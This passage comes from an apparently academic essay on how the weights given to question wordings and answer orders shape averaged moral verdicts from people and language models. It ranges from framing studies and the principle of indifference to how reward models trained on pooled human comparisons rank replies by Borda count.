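If the verdict-first prompt has weight w and the free-form advice prompt has weight 1 − w, the averaged blame rate is 9.2 + 29.0w percent. But 21% of the free-form replies contained no verdict, so the result also depends on how the researcher treats those replies. The table assumes that every verdict-first reply contained a verdict.

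| Weight on verdict-first prompt | No verdict counts as no blame | Replies with no verdict left out | No verdict counts as 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| 75% | 31% | 32% | 34% |
| 50% | 24% | 25% | 29% |
| 25% | 16% | 18% | 24% |
| 0% | 9% | 12% | 20% |

The last column counts missing verdicts as 0.5, the value Scherrer and colleagues entered when a question form produced no valid reply. With all the weight on free-form advice, this raises the rate by 10.5 points compared with counting them as no blame. Moving 36% of the weight to the verdict-first prompt would raise it by the same amount.

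The exact figures are uncertain. Because the sample was balanced, neither 38.2% nor 9.2% is the rate for ordinary posts, where the models blamed the other party in 55.6% of cases. Free-form advice is also hard to classify. Two human annotators chose the same one of the five categories for only 66.1% of the replies they checked, though they agreed on whether the narrator was at fault for 88.7%. The direction of the change is better supported. Across the full sample of 1,200 original and altered posts, changing the prompt moved 1,715 verdicts from faulting the narrator to clearing them, and only 395 the other way.

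All four models are now old. At the time, four models built to reason before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still had a flip rate of 19.4% on the same sample.

### Opposite questions put to newer models

A consistent judge who says yes to "Do you approve?" should say no to "Do you oppose?". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested this on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models with 20 moral dilemmas, each with one option that breaks a moral rule for the greater good. Huang took the probability that a model favours this option when "yes" means support and subtracted the probability when "no" means support, so a consistent judge scores 0.

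With extended reasoning off and "yes" printed before "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91, though on fewer usable answers than planned. It answered "no" to almost everything, so its support for the option was very low under "approve" and very high under "oppose". With a gap that large, equal weights must give a mean support between about 0.46 and 0.54. As with the imaginary model that always picks the first option, the verdict depends on the weights. Printing "no" first brought the score closer to zero, at −0.49.

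Some newer models do better on this test but are biased in another way. GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08 with its reasoning turned off, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, it favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42, whether the question asked about approving or opposing. A researcher who checked only yes/no questions could wrongly conclude that the weights on "approve" and "oppose" hardly matter for lettered questions either. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning showed only small effects of all kinds, but each of the 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one effect distinguishable from zero.

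In *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (October 2026), Huang, Lu and Cai extended the approach to six languages and eight models, including GPT-6.1 sol and Claude Opus 5. They collected 1.1 million replies on up to 105 short stories. They asked each question with opposite terms, such as "wrong" and "right", and defined *keying bias* as half the gap between the two results. For plain yes/no questions, the average bias was −0.11, a full gap of 22 percentage points. Because the models tended to answer "no", they condemned an act less often when asked whether it was wrong than when asked whether it was right. The gap was about 10 points for GPT-6.1 sol and 38 for Qwen3.8-27B.

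Negative questions introduce an error that weighting cannot correct. A "yes" to "Do you not agree?" can mean "I agree" or "I do not agree", depending on the language and the speaker. Huang and colleagues compared the first word of each reply with the full sentence, and found that a fixed rule for interpreting that word contradicted the sentence in 31.3% of replies to negative questions and 3.3% of replies to plain ones. Much of the apparent change in verdict therefore came from misreading the answers.

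Many stories also drew the same verdict under every wording. When the models answered in a free sentence, 81% of the story scores were at one end of the scale, compared with 49% when they chose from lettered options. Each score was an average over both wordings of several questions, so it could reach the end only if every wording produced the same answer. Changing the weights cannot change those scores. These percentages leave out replies that took both sides or neither, which made up about 15% of the free sentences. The stories include clear violations as well as contested cases.

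### Paraphrased questionnaires and judge prompts

Paraphrasing can change a comparison even when most answers stay similar. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models, the newest being GPT-5.2, the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire. They reworded the statements by machine-translating them into German and back. Answers to the original and reworded English statements correlated at 0.92.

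A correlation can stay high when many answers move in the same direction. The English rewording moved four of the five models between 0.9 and 2.5 units to the right on the economic scale. All five had originally been within 1.4 units of one another. Even a 2.5-unit move would have left any of these four left of centre, so the weights on the two versions matter much more for ranking the models than for classifying them as left or right of centre. Levy Yeyati and colleagues collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, so the wording may not account for the whole shift.

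Paraphrased instructions had a larger effect in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. The paper measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Models given the same prompt five times scored 0.89, and human annotators given differently worded instructions scored 0.80. Across five wordings of a prompt, the models averaged 0.47 when judging whether an answer was correct and 0.69 when judging whether the evidence supported it. For subjective qualities of a dialogue, such as whether a reply was interesting, the averages were 0.26 to 0.39.

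None of these tasks involved moral judgment, and on a five- or ten-point scale this kappa counts a one-point difference as complete disagreement. But moral questions resemble the subjective tasks more than the factual ones. Along with the results from the Reddit posts, this suggests that rewording the instructions changes verdicts more than lightly editing the case does.

### How close a case must be for the weights to decide it

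Raising the weight on one of two framings from 50% to 70% moves the average by a fifth of the gap between their verdicts. The table applies this to some of the gaps above, in percentage points.

| Two framings | Judges | Gap | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved or lost, adjusted for missing studies | People, in an evenly divided case | 9 | 2 |
| Lives saved or lost, as published | People, in an evenly divided case | 20 | 4 |
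| Opposite terms in a yes/no question | Eight models tested in October 2026 | 22 | 4 |
| Verdict first or free-form advice | Four older models, share of narrators blamed | 29 | 6 |
| "Approve" or "oppose", with "yes" printed first | Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning | 91 | 18 |

Such a change in weights can reverse the majority verdict on a single case only if the equal-weight average differs from one half by less than the amount in the last column. Surface edits and near-synonyms usually move verdicts so little that reweighting them could reverse the majority only in cases already close to an even split. For models, the weights matter much more when a wording set mixes opposite questions, narrative viewpoints or answer formats, and when the case is contested. Scherrer and colleagues' six question forms mix answer formats, so their weights need more scrutiny than those for a list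 of light paraphrases.

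## When is it neutral to weight all wordings and orders equally?

Equal weighting is easy to defend on practical grounds. Anyone can recompute the average from the verdicts for each framing, and a researcher who commits to equal weights in advance cannot adjust them after seeing the results. Survey experiments come close to equal weighting when they give each wording to about the same number of people, as Tversky and Kahneman did.

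The theoretical defence is the *principle of indifference*, which Norton (2008) states in *Ignorance and Indifference*: if we have no grounds for preferring one outcome over any other, we should assign equal belief to each. For a die roll, each face gets one sixth. By the same reasoning, a researcher with five wordings and no reason to trust one more than another should give each a fifth of the weight.

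The principle does not apply to wordings as directly as it does to dice. Exactly one face of a die will come up, whereas a researcher can use all five wordings. To apply the principle, the researcher has to treat each weight as a probability. It could be the chance that the next person to ask about the case will use that wording. But having no reason to expect one wording over another does not show that people use them equally often. Jaynes (1973) concedes the general point in *The Well-Posed Problem*, a strong defence of the principle. The weight could instead be the researcher's degree of belief that this wording, out of the five, brings out what the judge really thinks. The principle does apply to beliefs of that kind, but it then faces a much older objection.

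### The answer depends on how one divides the possibilities

Keynes, who gave the principle its name in 1921, also described its main difficulty. Suppose a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we know nothing else about him. Indifference between the three gives France a probability of one third. If we group Ireland and Great Britain as the British Isles, indifference between the two remaining possibilities gives France one half. Philosophers call a way of dividing up the possibilities a *partition*, and they call the answer's dependence on it *partition dependence*.

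The best-known case comes from the nineteenth-century French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Someone draws a chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle, at random. How likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel sets out three answers, each spreading probability evenly over a different quantity.

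| Quantity treated as evenly spread | When the chord is longer than the side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of the chord at a fixed point on the circle | It lies within the triangle's 60° corner, out of 180° | 1/3 |
| Distance from the centre to the chord's midpoint | The distance is less than half the radius | 1/2 |
| Position of the midpoint within the circle's area | The midpoint lies in an inner circle with a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

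Jaynes argued that the problem does have a single answer. Suppose someone tosses long straws at a circle on the floor. The problem doesn't specify the circle's exact size or location, so the answer should not change if the circle is moved slightly or drawn a little smaller. Only the second row of the table meets this condition. For example, if the midpoints were spread evenly over the area of one circle, they would not be spread evenly over the area of a slightly displaced one. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws at a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched the prediction.

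Shackel objects that Bertrand asked about random chords in general, while Jaynes answered a narrower question about straws, because a straw can cross several circles at once and nothing in the original problem links one circle's chords to another's. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* also argues that the same symmetries can produce any of the three answers, depending on how a chord is selected.

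Another response is that Bertrand treated several questions as one, and that each has a definite answer once someone specifies how to pick the chord. Shackel cites the philosopher van Fraassen's reply that the principle of indifference was supposed to work without that information. A similar reply applies to wordings. If a researcher specifies how to draw a wording at random, the weights follow from that procedure rather than from the principle of indifference.

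*Typical Worlds* (2019) observes that which partition seems natural often depends on a person's interests. Eva's *Principles of Indifference* (2019) reports that such paradoxes have led most philosophers to reject the principle of indifference as a rule of ideal rationality. Norton thinks the principle is sound and the mistake is to represent complete ignorance with probabilities. On this view, equal probabilities are appropriate only when we already know enough to pick out the right partition. Norton's alternative gives the same degree of belief to "Ireland", "Great Britain" and "Ireland or Great Britain", which no set of probabilities can do if each country is possible. A researcher who wants an averaged verdict can't use this alternative, because weights have to sum to one.

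### Five wordings, two verdicts

An invented example shows the same problem with wordings. A researcher asks whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to rescue five others. Four of the wordings describe the act as killing one person, and each draws 40% approval. The fifth describes it as saving five people and draws 70%. With equal weight for each wording, the averaged verdict is

(40 + 40 + 40 + 40 + 70) / 5 = 46%

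and the majority is against the act. But the researcher could also see this as a list of two types of wording, "kill one" and "save five". With equal weight for each type, the average is (40 + 70) / 2 = 55%, and the majority is in favour. Both calculations use equal weights and the same answers.

The critical weight on "save five" is (0.5 − 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.4), or one third. If all wordings are weighted equally, whether "save five" gets at least that much weight depends on how many "kill one" wordings are included.

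| Number of "kill one" wordings | Weight on the single "save five" wording | Averaged verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 46% |
| 9 | 10% | 43% |

Going from one "kill one" wording to nine gives that framing more weight in the average but reveals nothing new about the judge, because the extra wordings are near-duplicates that draw the same 40%. Whoever or whatever generates the paraphrases therefore sets the weights. If a language model produces variations on "kill" more readily than on "save", that tendency will decide the verdict.

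Filtering wordings has the same effect as generating them. In their study of six languages, Huang and colleagues had two translation services and two language models produce a version of each story in each language, and used two of the four. An automatic check flagged 184 versions for problems such as unusual length, and the researchers read these and rejected 71. They had good reasons to check quality, but if a filter like this rejects more "save five" wordings than "kill one" wordings, it changes the average just as explicitly changing the weights would.

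A researcher could be indifferent between the two partitions as well, but someone would still have to draw up the list of partitions, just as with the list of wordings, and the verdict can depend on which ones are included. Averaging 46% and 55% gives 50.5%, a bare majority in favour. Now suppose that three of the "kill one" wordings are questions, while the fourth and the "save five" wording are statements to agree or disagree with. Weighting questions and statements equally gives 47.5%, and averaging all three partitions gives 49.5%, a bare majority against. Shackel calls indifference between partitions meta-indifference and argues that it doesn't rescue the principle.

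Asking people to choose the weights may not avoid the problem either. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* found that people's probability estimates lean towards equal shares across the events the analyst lists. The phrasing of a question can have a similar effect. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003) compares asking how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week with asking how likely it is that the hottest day will be Sunday. The first question suggests two possibilities and pulls estimates towards one half, while the second suggests seven and pulls them towards one seventh. A replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supported the general finding but found that it depended more on context than expected. These experiments were about the probability of events, but if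 people choose weights for wordings in a similar way, a panel shown five wordings will lean towards giving each a fifth, and a panel shown two types of wording will lean towards giving each type half.

Equal weighting is therefore neutral only relative to a particular list of wordings and orders. Giving less weight to wordings that closely resemble others could correct for this, but it requires choosing a measure of resemblance. The next section discusses such weights.

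### Why orders are different

Unlike the five wordings, the possible orders of k items form a complete list, so nobody can add a near-duplicate. The list has k! members (k × (k − 1) × … × 1), which means two orders for two items, six for three and 24 for four. There is also an argument for weighting the orders equally that doesn't rely on a general appeal to ignorance.

Jaynes sets out the argument for probabilities in *The Quantitative Rules*, a chapter of a book on probability theory. Take two propositions, labelled 1 and 2, and imagine a second problem that is identical except that the labels are swapped. Whatever we know, the proposition labelled 1 in the first problem must have the same probability as the one labelled 2 in the second, because they are the same proposition. Now suppose we know nothing about one proposition that we don't also know about the other. Then the two problems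 look identical even with their labels, so the proposition labelled 1 must have the same probability in both. So propositions 1 and 2 must be equally probable. Otherwise, swapping the labels would give different probabilities from the same information.

The same reasoning applies to the order in which a question lists two actions. If a researcher gives 70% of the weight to "refuse, assist" and 30% to "assist, refuse", swapping the two actions changes the weights to 30% and 70%. A researcher who has no reason to treat the actions differently should choose weights that the swap leaves unchanged, which means 50% each. With k actions, relabelling can turn any order into any other, so all k! orders should get the same weight.

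For answer options there is a further argument, from arithmetic. Suppose a judge must choose between two actions, and picks action 1 with probability x when it is listed first and y when it is listed second. A researcher decides to measure support for each action by giving weight u to the order that lists that action first. Support for action 1 is then ux + (1 − u)y, and support for action 2 is u(1 − y) + (1 − u)(1 − x). These add up to

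1 + (2u − 1)(x − y)

The judge picks exactly one action each time, so the support for the two actions should sum to one. If order makes any difference, the sum is one only when u is one half. For the imaginary model that always picks the first option, setting u to one would give both actions 100% support.

Experimenters weight orders equally by *counterbalancing*, which means giving each order to the same number of participants and pooling the answers. But the number of possible orders soon becomes unmanageable. The 15 stories in O'Hara and colleagues' experiment have about 1.3 trillion. A smaller design rotates the list, so that three stories appear as ABC, BCA and CAB. Each story then appears once in each position, but A comes before B in two of the three orders. If reading A affects people's judgment of B, that effect gets two thirds of the weight under rotation, compared with half under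 the full set of six orders. Rotation keeps only some of the symmetries of the full set, so it is neutral about position but not about which story comes before which.

### What equal weights cancel

Counterbalancing also has a statistical purpose. If being listed first raises support for an action as much as being listed second lowers it, the two shifts cancel in an equal-weight average.

Percentages can't always shift by equal amounts, because they can't go above 100 or below 0. Huang therefore fitted a model in which the format raises the log-odds of an answer in one form and lowers them by the same amount in the other. Suppose a judge's underlying log-odds in favour of an action are 1, which is a probability of 73%, and the format shifts them by 2. The two forms then give 95% and 27%, with an equal-weight average of 61%. This understates the judge's support but is still correctly above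 50%. Weights of 30% on the first form and 70% on the second would give 47%, which wrongly implies that the judge leans against the action.

In this model, equal weights put the average on the correct side of one half however strong the pull is. Let a be the judge's underlying log-odds, b the pull, and σ(t) the probability that corresponds to log-odds t. The average is above one half when σ(a + b) + σ(a − b) > 1. Since 1 − σ(a + b) = σ(−a − b), this is the same as a − b > −a − b, or a > 0. Under any other weighting, a strong enough pull can reverse a close verdict.

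The guarantee depends on the pull being equally strong in both directions, which Huang lists among the model's assumptions. If listing an action first helps it more than listing it second hurts it, equal weights don't remove all of the bias. The relabelling argument doesn't need this assumption, but it only gives a reason to treat the two actions alike. It doesn't show that the average recovers anyone's underlying view.

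### Pairs of opposite questions

Equal weights have the same justification for some pairs of questions, such as "Is it wrong?" and "Is it right?", where swapping the two terms turns each question into the other. Huang and colleagues treat the answers to both as answers about a single proposition, such as "the act was wrong", so a "no" to "Is it right?" counts as a judgment that the act was wrong. They then take the plain average.

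Opposite questions are useful because models have answering habits that are unrelated to the case. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. Turning a neutral A/B question in English into a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Those models are old, but the newer ones that Huang and colleagues tested also favoured "no". Averaging the two questions with equal weight tends to cancel the effects of such a habit.

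The arithmetic argument also applies here. Suppose a model calls an act wrong in 50% of replies to "Is it wrong?" and 72% of replies to "Is it right?", a gap equal to the average that Huang and colleagues found. A researcher who measured each verdict only with the question that names it would report 50% wrong and 28% right, leaving 22% unaccounted for. Equal weights give 61% and 39%, which sum to 100%.

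Balancing one feature of a question leaves the others unbalanced. When Huang and colleagues asked models to choose between lettered statements, the models tended to favour the statement containing the term named in the question, and also the statement listed second. Reversing the order doesn't offset the first tendency. To balance both, a researcher needs to name each term in the question under each order and weight the four resulting forms equally.

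All of this assumes the terms are exact opposites. Someone who thinks an act is permissible but nothing to be proud of might say no to both "Is it wrong?" and "Is it right?". The scoring rule counts the first answer as a vote against "wrong" and the second as a vote for "wrong", so the average is one half and the person looks undecided, even though their answers are consistent. "Approve" and "oppose" have the same problem, since many people do neither, and Huang describes them only as intended complements.

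In Huang's study, when models stated their decisions in their own words and another model classified them, the results for individual dilemmas had a median correlation of 0.87 with the balanced averages. This is some evidence for using balanced averages to rank dilemmas from least to most supported. It is weaker evidence for equal weights, because a correlation doesn't change if every score shifts by the same amount. If a format moved all the verdicts by 10 points, unequal weights could produce an equally high correlation but put the majority on the wrong side in close cases.

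### Why paraphrases lack this symmetry

Jaynes's argument doesn't justify giving each of the five wordings a fifth of the weight, even though numbering them 1 to 5 is arbitrary. The argument requires information that doesn't distinguish between the items, and here the researcher knows that four of the wordings are variations on one description and the fifth is not. The list still fits that account if two "kill one" wordings trade places, but not if a "kill one" wording trades places with the "save five" wording.

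Symmetry under the remaining exchanges requires the four "kill one" wordings to have the same weight, c, which leaves 1 − 4c for the "save five" wording. But c can be anything from 0 to one quarter, so the averaged verdict can be anything from 40% to 70%. It favours the act if c is below one sixth and opposes it if c is above that. The verdict therefore depends on how much weight each type of wording gets, which symmetry leaves open. Symmetry fixes only how that weight is divided within a type, which makes no difference in this example.

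Norton gives two conditions for a pair of descriptions to be symmetric in the sense the argument needs. They must describe exactly the same possibilities and differ only by a relabelling of terms, and the same change must turn each into the other. Reversing two options meets both conditions, but paraphrasing usually meets neither. "Kill" and "end the life of" differ in length, tone and familiarity, so replacing one with the other is more than a relabelling. Paraphrasing a paraphrase also doesn't reliably restore the original. Levy Yeyati and colleagues, for example, reworded a questionnaire by translating it into German and back, which worked only because the resulting text differed from the original.

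The disease problem comes closer than most, because replacing "200 will be saved" with "400 will die" is reversible and the two texts form a natural pair. But "saved" names a good outcome and "die" a bad one, so the words are not interchangeable labels. The replacement also leaves the sure programme sure and the gamble a gamble, so the two answers don't trade places. The arithmetic argument therefore doesn't apply, because support for the two programmes still sums to 100% even if the "saved" text gets 70% of the weight.

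No comparable symmetry is known for paraphrases in general. A researcher could generate them from a fixed template, with one slot for the verb and another for the adjective, and weight every combination equally. The list would then include every wording the template allows. But someone still has to choose the words for each slot, and including four synonyms for "kill" but only one phrase for "save" would recreate the original problem.

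Real wording sets often mix the two kinds of variation. Scherrer and colleagues' six equally weighted question forms, for example, combine three templates with two orders. Relabelling the actions justifies splitting each template's weight equally between the two orders, but it doesn't justify giving each template a third of the total. *A/B* and *Repeat* both ask the model to choose an action, while *Compare* asks for a yes or no. Someone who weighted these two types of question equally would give *Compare* half the total weight, which would move the averaged verdict by one sixth of the difference between *Compare* and the mean of the other two. A difference of 30 percentage points would move the average by 5.

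### When one position is special

The argument for weighting orders equally is weaker when the items are separate moral cases than when they are answer options. When people judge several cases in a row, their earlier answers may influence later ones. If so, only the first judgment is free of influence from the other cases, and a researcher who wants to know what people think of a case on its own has a reason to count only the judgments of people who saw it first.

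Suppose, in another invented example, that 60% of people approve of an act when they judge it first and 38% approve when they have just judged a different case. Counterbalancing gives 49% approval, a narrow majority against the act. Giving first judgments more than about 55% of the weight produces a majority in favour, and counting only first judgments raises approval to 60%. The problem grows with the number of cases, because when 15 stories are fully counterbalanced, first judgments of each story get only a fifteenth of the weight.

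The rule "for each case, count only the judgments made when it came first" is compatible with relabelling, because it treats all the cases alike and stays the same if someone renames them. So does any rule that gives each position its own weight, as long as those weights are the same for every case. Relabelling forces the orders to have equal weights only if the researcher uses a single set of order weights for all the cases. If each case can have its own set, symmetry between the cases doesn't determine the relative value of the positions. For answer options, the requirement that the shares sum to one supplies the missing constraint, but approval rates for separate cases don't have to sum to any fixed total.

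Later judgments may be better than first ones if seeing several cases helps people notice a principle that they would want to apply to all of them. A researcher with that view would give more weight to the last position, which has only 38% approval in the example. Measuring the order effect more precisely wouldn't resolve the disagreement between this researcher and one who favors the first position, because both can accept the same percentages.

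Researchers testing language models can often avoid having to weight different case orders. Huang sent each dilemma in a separate request, with no memory of earlier ones, so the order of the cases didn't matter, though the order of the answer options still had to be balanced. The equivalent with people is to give each participant a single case. For 15 stories, that takes 15 times as many participants to collect the same number of judgments per story. A counterbalanced experiment already contains a smaller version of this design, because each story comes first for some participants. A researcher can report those first-position answers separately to show whether the verdict depends on the weight given to later ones.

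## What weighting does a model learn when nobody chooses one?

A researcher who records which framing produced each judgment can choose the weights later. Many collections of judgments lack this record because someone merged the answers to several wordings and kept only the totals. Pooling weights each framing by its share of the answers, as in the disease problem, and without the record nobody can recompute the average with different weights.

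Language models learn from data of this kind. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which gives every reply a numerical score. They then adjust the language model to produce replies with higher scores.

### How a reward model pools judgments

The standard training method assumes the *Bradley–Terry–Luce model* of choice. If replies a and b have scores u(a) and u(b), a person picks a with probability

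P(a over b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

The formula has one score per reply and no term for anything else that influenced the choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such influences *hidden context*. They write z for the hidden context of a judgment and D_z for its distribution in the data. In their invented example, a chatbot helps school students apply to college, and most of the customers who give feedback have high incomes. These customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, US aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. If 80% of the feedback comes from high-income customers, they have 80% of the weight, though the developer never chose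 that weighting.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned scores rank replies by their *Borda count*, a quantity from an eighteenth-century voting rule. With n replies, the Borda count of a is

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b P(a over b)

where P(a over b) is now the actual share of the pooled comparisons with b that a wins. This is a's average win rate. The proof depends on what happens when training has found the best scores. If a reply won more often than its score predicted, a higher score would fit the data better, and if it won less often, a lower score would. So at the best fit, each reply's predicted win rate matches its actual one, apart from a small correction for a penalty on extreme scores. Because the predicted win rate rises with the score, the reply that wins more often must have the higher score.

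*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation behind this result to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. It also states the theorem more generally. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that every pair of replies is equally likely to be compared, but the ranking still follows the average win rate if some replies appear more often than others, with the frequent replies counting for more in the average.

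Siththaranjan and colleagues do not discuss the wording of moral cases, but their theorem applies to any hidden context, so z can be the framing. If framing f supplies a share w_f of the comparisons for every pair, then

BC(a) = Σ_f w_f BC_f(a)

where BC_f(a) is a's average win rate under framing f. This has the same form as the averaged verdict V_w, with a win rate in place of the share of judgments favouring an answer. The weights are the framings' shares of the data.

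The theorem applies here only if each reply's score can be adjusted independently and the framing is hidden from the model. A real reward model is a neural network that uses the same parameters to score all replies, so the first condition may fail. Halpern and colleagues report that this sharing can make a reward model rank two replies in the opposite order from the one every annotator chose. The second condition depends on the type of framing. A reward model's input is normally the prompt and the reply, which include the description of the case but not the raters' instructions or the order of the replies on their screens. A model that can tell two descriptions apart may learn a different ranking for each and so reproduce the framing effect instead of averaging over it.

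### Merging two sets of instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden instructions on a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had been told to pick the more helpful and honest reply in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and another on the merged data, which did not record which instruction the raters had followed. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply.

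| Training data | Jailbreaks where the harmful reply scores higher | Agreement with raters on which reply is more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves merged | 25.1% | 68.2% |

These instructions concern different criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than two framings of one question. They still show how the make-up of a dataset can determine the way a model resolves a conflict. The merged model learned its compromise from data split half and half, and a different split would presumably have led to a different compromise, although the researchers tried only this one.

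They also trained reward models that give each reply a range of possible scores. In one version, differences between replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness half and 77% for the harmlessness half, but only 53% for the merged data. A developer can therefore detect that an unrecorded factor is affecting the judgments, but the method does not identify the factor or recover its shares.

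### When the ranking overrides the majority

Borda counts can also produce a ranking that the majority rejects. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot what to do about a colleague's repeated mistakes. The chatbot can advise reporting the colleague, talking to them privately, or staying silent. Raters rank these replies after reading a summary of the case that the reward model never sees. One version of the summary emphasises the patients a report would protect, and everyone who reads it ranks reporting first, talking second and silence last. The other emphasises the career a report would end, and everyone who reads it ranks talking first, silence second and reporting last.

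Let q be the share of the data that uses the patients wording. "Report" beats each of the other two replies in a share q of comparisons, so its average win rate is q. "Talk" always beats "silence" and beats "report" in a share 1 − q of comparisons, so its average win rate is 1 − q/2.

| Share of the patients wording | Win rate of "report" | Win rate of "talk" | Win rate of "silence" | Highest score |
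|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 77.5% | 27.5% | Talk |
| 60% | 60% | 70% | 20% | Talk |
| 70% | 70% | 65% | 15% | Report |

A majority of raters prefers "report" to "talk" when q is above one half, but the reward model ranks "report" higher only when q > 1 − q/2, or when q is above two thirds. When q is between one half and two thirds, the model ranks "talk" higher even though most raters prefer "report".

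"Talk" benefits because it never comes last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones. Someone could defend that as a good way to handle moral disagreement, but a developer who adopts the standard training method makes this substantive choice, perhaps without noticing.

According to Halpern and colleagues, the developers of many prominent systems instead clean the data by keeping only the majority's choice for each pair and discarding the size of the majority as noise. Training then ranks replies by how many pairwise comparisons they win. In the example, "report" wins both of its comparisons once q exceeds one half, so this step alone lowers the threshold from two thirds to one half.

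The mix of framings can also differ between pairs. Suppose the patients wording makes up a share q₁ of the comparisons between "report" and "talk", and a share q₂ of those between "report" and "silence". Then "report" ranks above "talk" only when 2q₁ + q₂ exceeds 2. If q₁ is 60%, q₂ must be above 80%. The framings used to compare "report" with "silence" can therefore determine whether "talk" comes first.

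The final stage of training can turn a small change in the shares into a large change in behaviour. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues describe, this stage multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(βu), where u is the score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the original model gives all three replies equally often, β is 20, and the penalty on extreme scores is negligible. Raising q from 65% to 69% then raises the probability of "report" from about 17% to about 90%. The language model can therefore end up close to certain even if the reward model used to train it averages over framings.

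### What a duplicate reply does

If the dataset contains two versions of "stay silent" that differ only in phrasing, and raters treat them identically, "report" still has an average win rate of q. But "talk" is now certain to win two comparisons instead of one, so its average rises to 1 − q/3. "Report" ranks higher only when q exceeds three quarters. At 70%, adding the duplicate moves "talk" from second place to first, although the raters' preferences haven't changed.

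The general rule is simple if a reply's comparison with itself counts as a tie. Let s be the combined share of "silence" replies among those that the others face. Then "report" ranks above "talk" when

q > (1 + s) / 2

With three replies, s is one third, so the threshold is two thirds. The duplicate raises s to one half. Duplicating "report" or "talk" instead would lower s to one quarter and the threshold to five eighths. So the ranking depends on the framings' shares of the judgments and the replies' shares of the comparisons, and nobody chose either set of weights.

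In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) define a test for this weakness. A training method is robust to approximate clones if adding a copy of an existing item changes the learned scores by an amount that approaches zero as the copy gets closer to the original. They used a population in which no single ranking has a majority to prove that the standard method fails this test.

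| Share of annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | a, b, c |
| 30% | c, a, b |
| 30% | b, c, a |

These annotators choose with some randomness, picking the better of two neighbouring items with odds of 10 to 1. Each item's win rates, including a tie with itself, sum to 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. After Procaccia and colleagues add an exact copy of c, b leads a by 2.14 to 2.04. The copy helps b because b does well against c, just as the second "silence" helped "talk".

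A developer can find and merge exact copies, but near-duplicates are harder to catch, and language models produce many of them. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model's replies tend to cluster around a few substantive answers, so the number of versions of each answer partly reflects how someone sampled and filtered the replies.

### Weighting by similarity

Procaccia and colleagues propose a remedy that gives less weight to items that are similar to many others. It represents each item as a point in a space where similar items are close together. An item's weight is the fraction of the space that is nearer to it than to any other item. Training then weights each comparison by the product of its two items' weights, and the resulting scores rank items by a weighted average win rate.

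They illustrate the weights with a square with sides of length 1. At first there are items at three corners, and then a near-duplicate of the top-right item appears a short distance to its left.

| Item | Weight with three items | Weight after adding the near-duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| Bottom right (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| Top right (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
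| Near-duplicate (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

If every item had equal weight, adding the duplicate would raise the top-right position's share of the total from a third to a half. With these weights, its share rises from 0.375 to 0.42, and the increase shrinks towards zero as the duplicate gets closer to the original. Procaccia and colleagues proved that scores trained with these weights are robust to approximate clones, provided that each annotator's opinion changes gradually across the space.

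They also tried the method on replies to the request "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions about food, art or romance. It also simulated three types of annotator, with the same 40/30/30 split and the same pattern of rankings as in the proof. A second dataset added descriptions about restaurants, which are near-duplicates of those about food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. With standard training, romance had the highest average score in the first dataset, but art had the highest in the second. With the similarity-based weights, the scores were roughly the same in both datasets, and romance was first in each.

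The experiment shows that the problem can occur in a noisy dataset where each comparison uses newly written text, as well as in the algebra. It doesn't show how common the problem is, because the researchers built the population so that a duplicate would change the winner. They acknowledge that ordinary descriptions of Paris might not divide so neatly into topics, and leave the frequency of near-duplicates in real data to further research.

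Another option is to change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues discuss *maximal lotteries*, which assign each reply a probability so that the mixture does at least as well as any other in head-to-head comparisons. Exact copies of a reply don't affect the outcome, but near-copies can, however close they are. In the nurse example, "report" would win under this rule whenever q exceeds one half, with or without a second "silence". The result would still depend on q, which depends on how often each summary happened to appear in the data.

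### From replies to wordings

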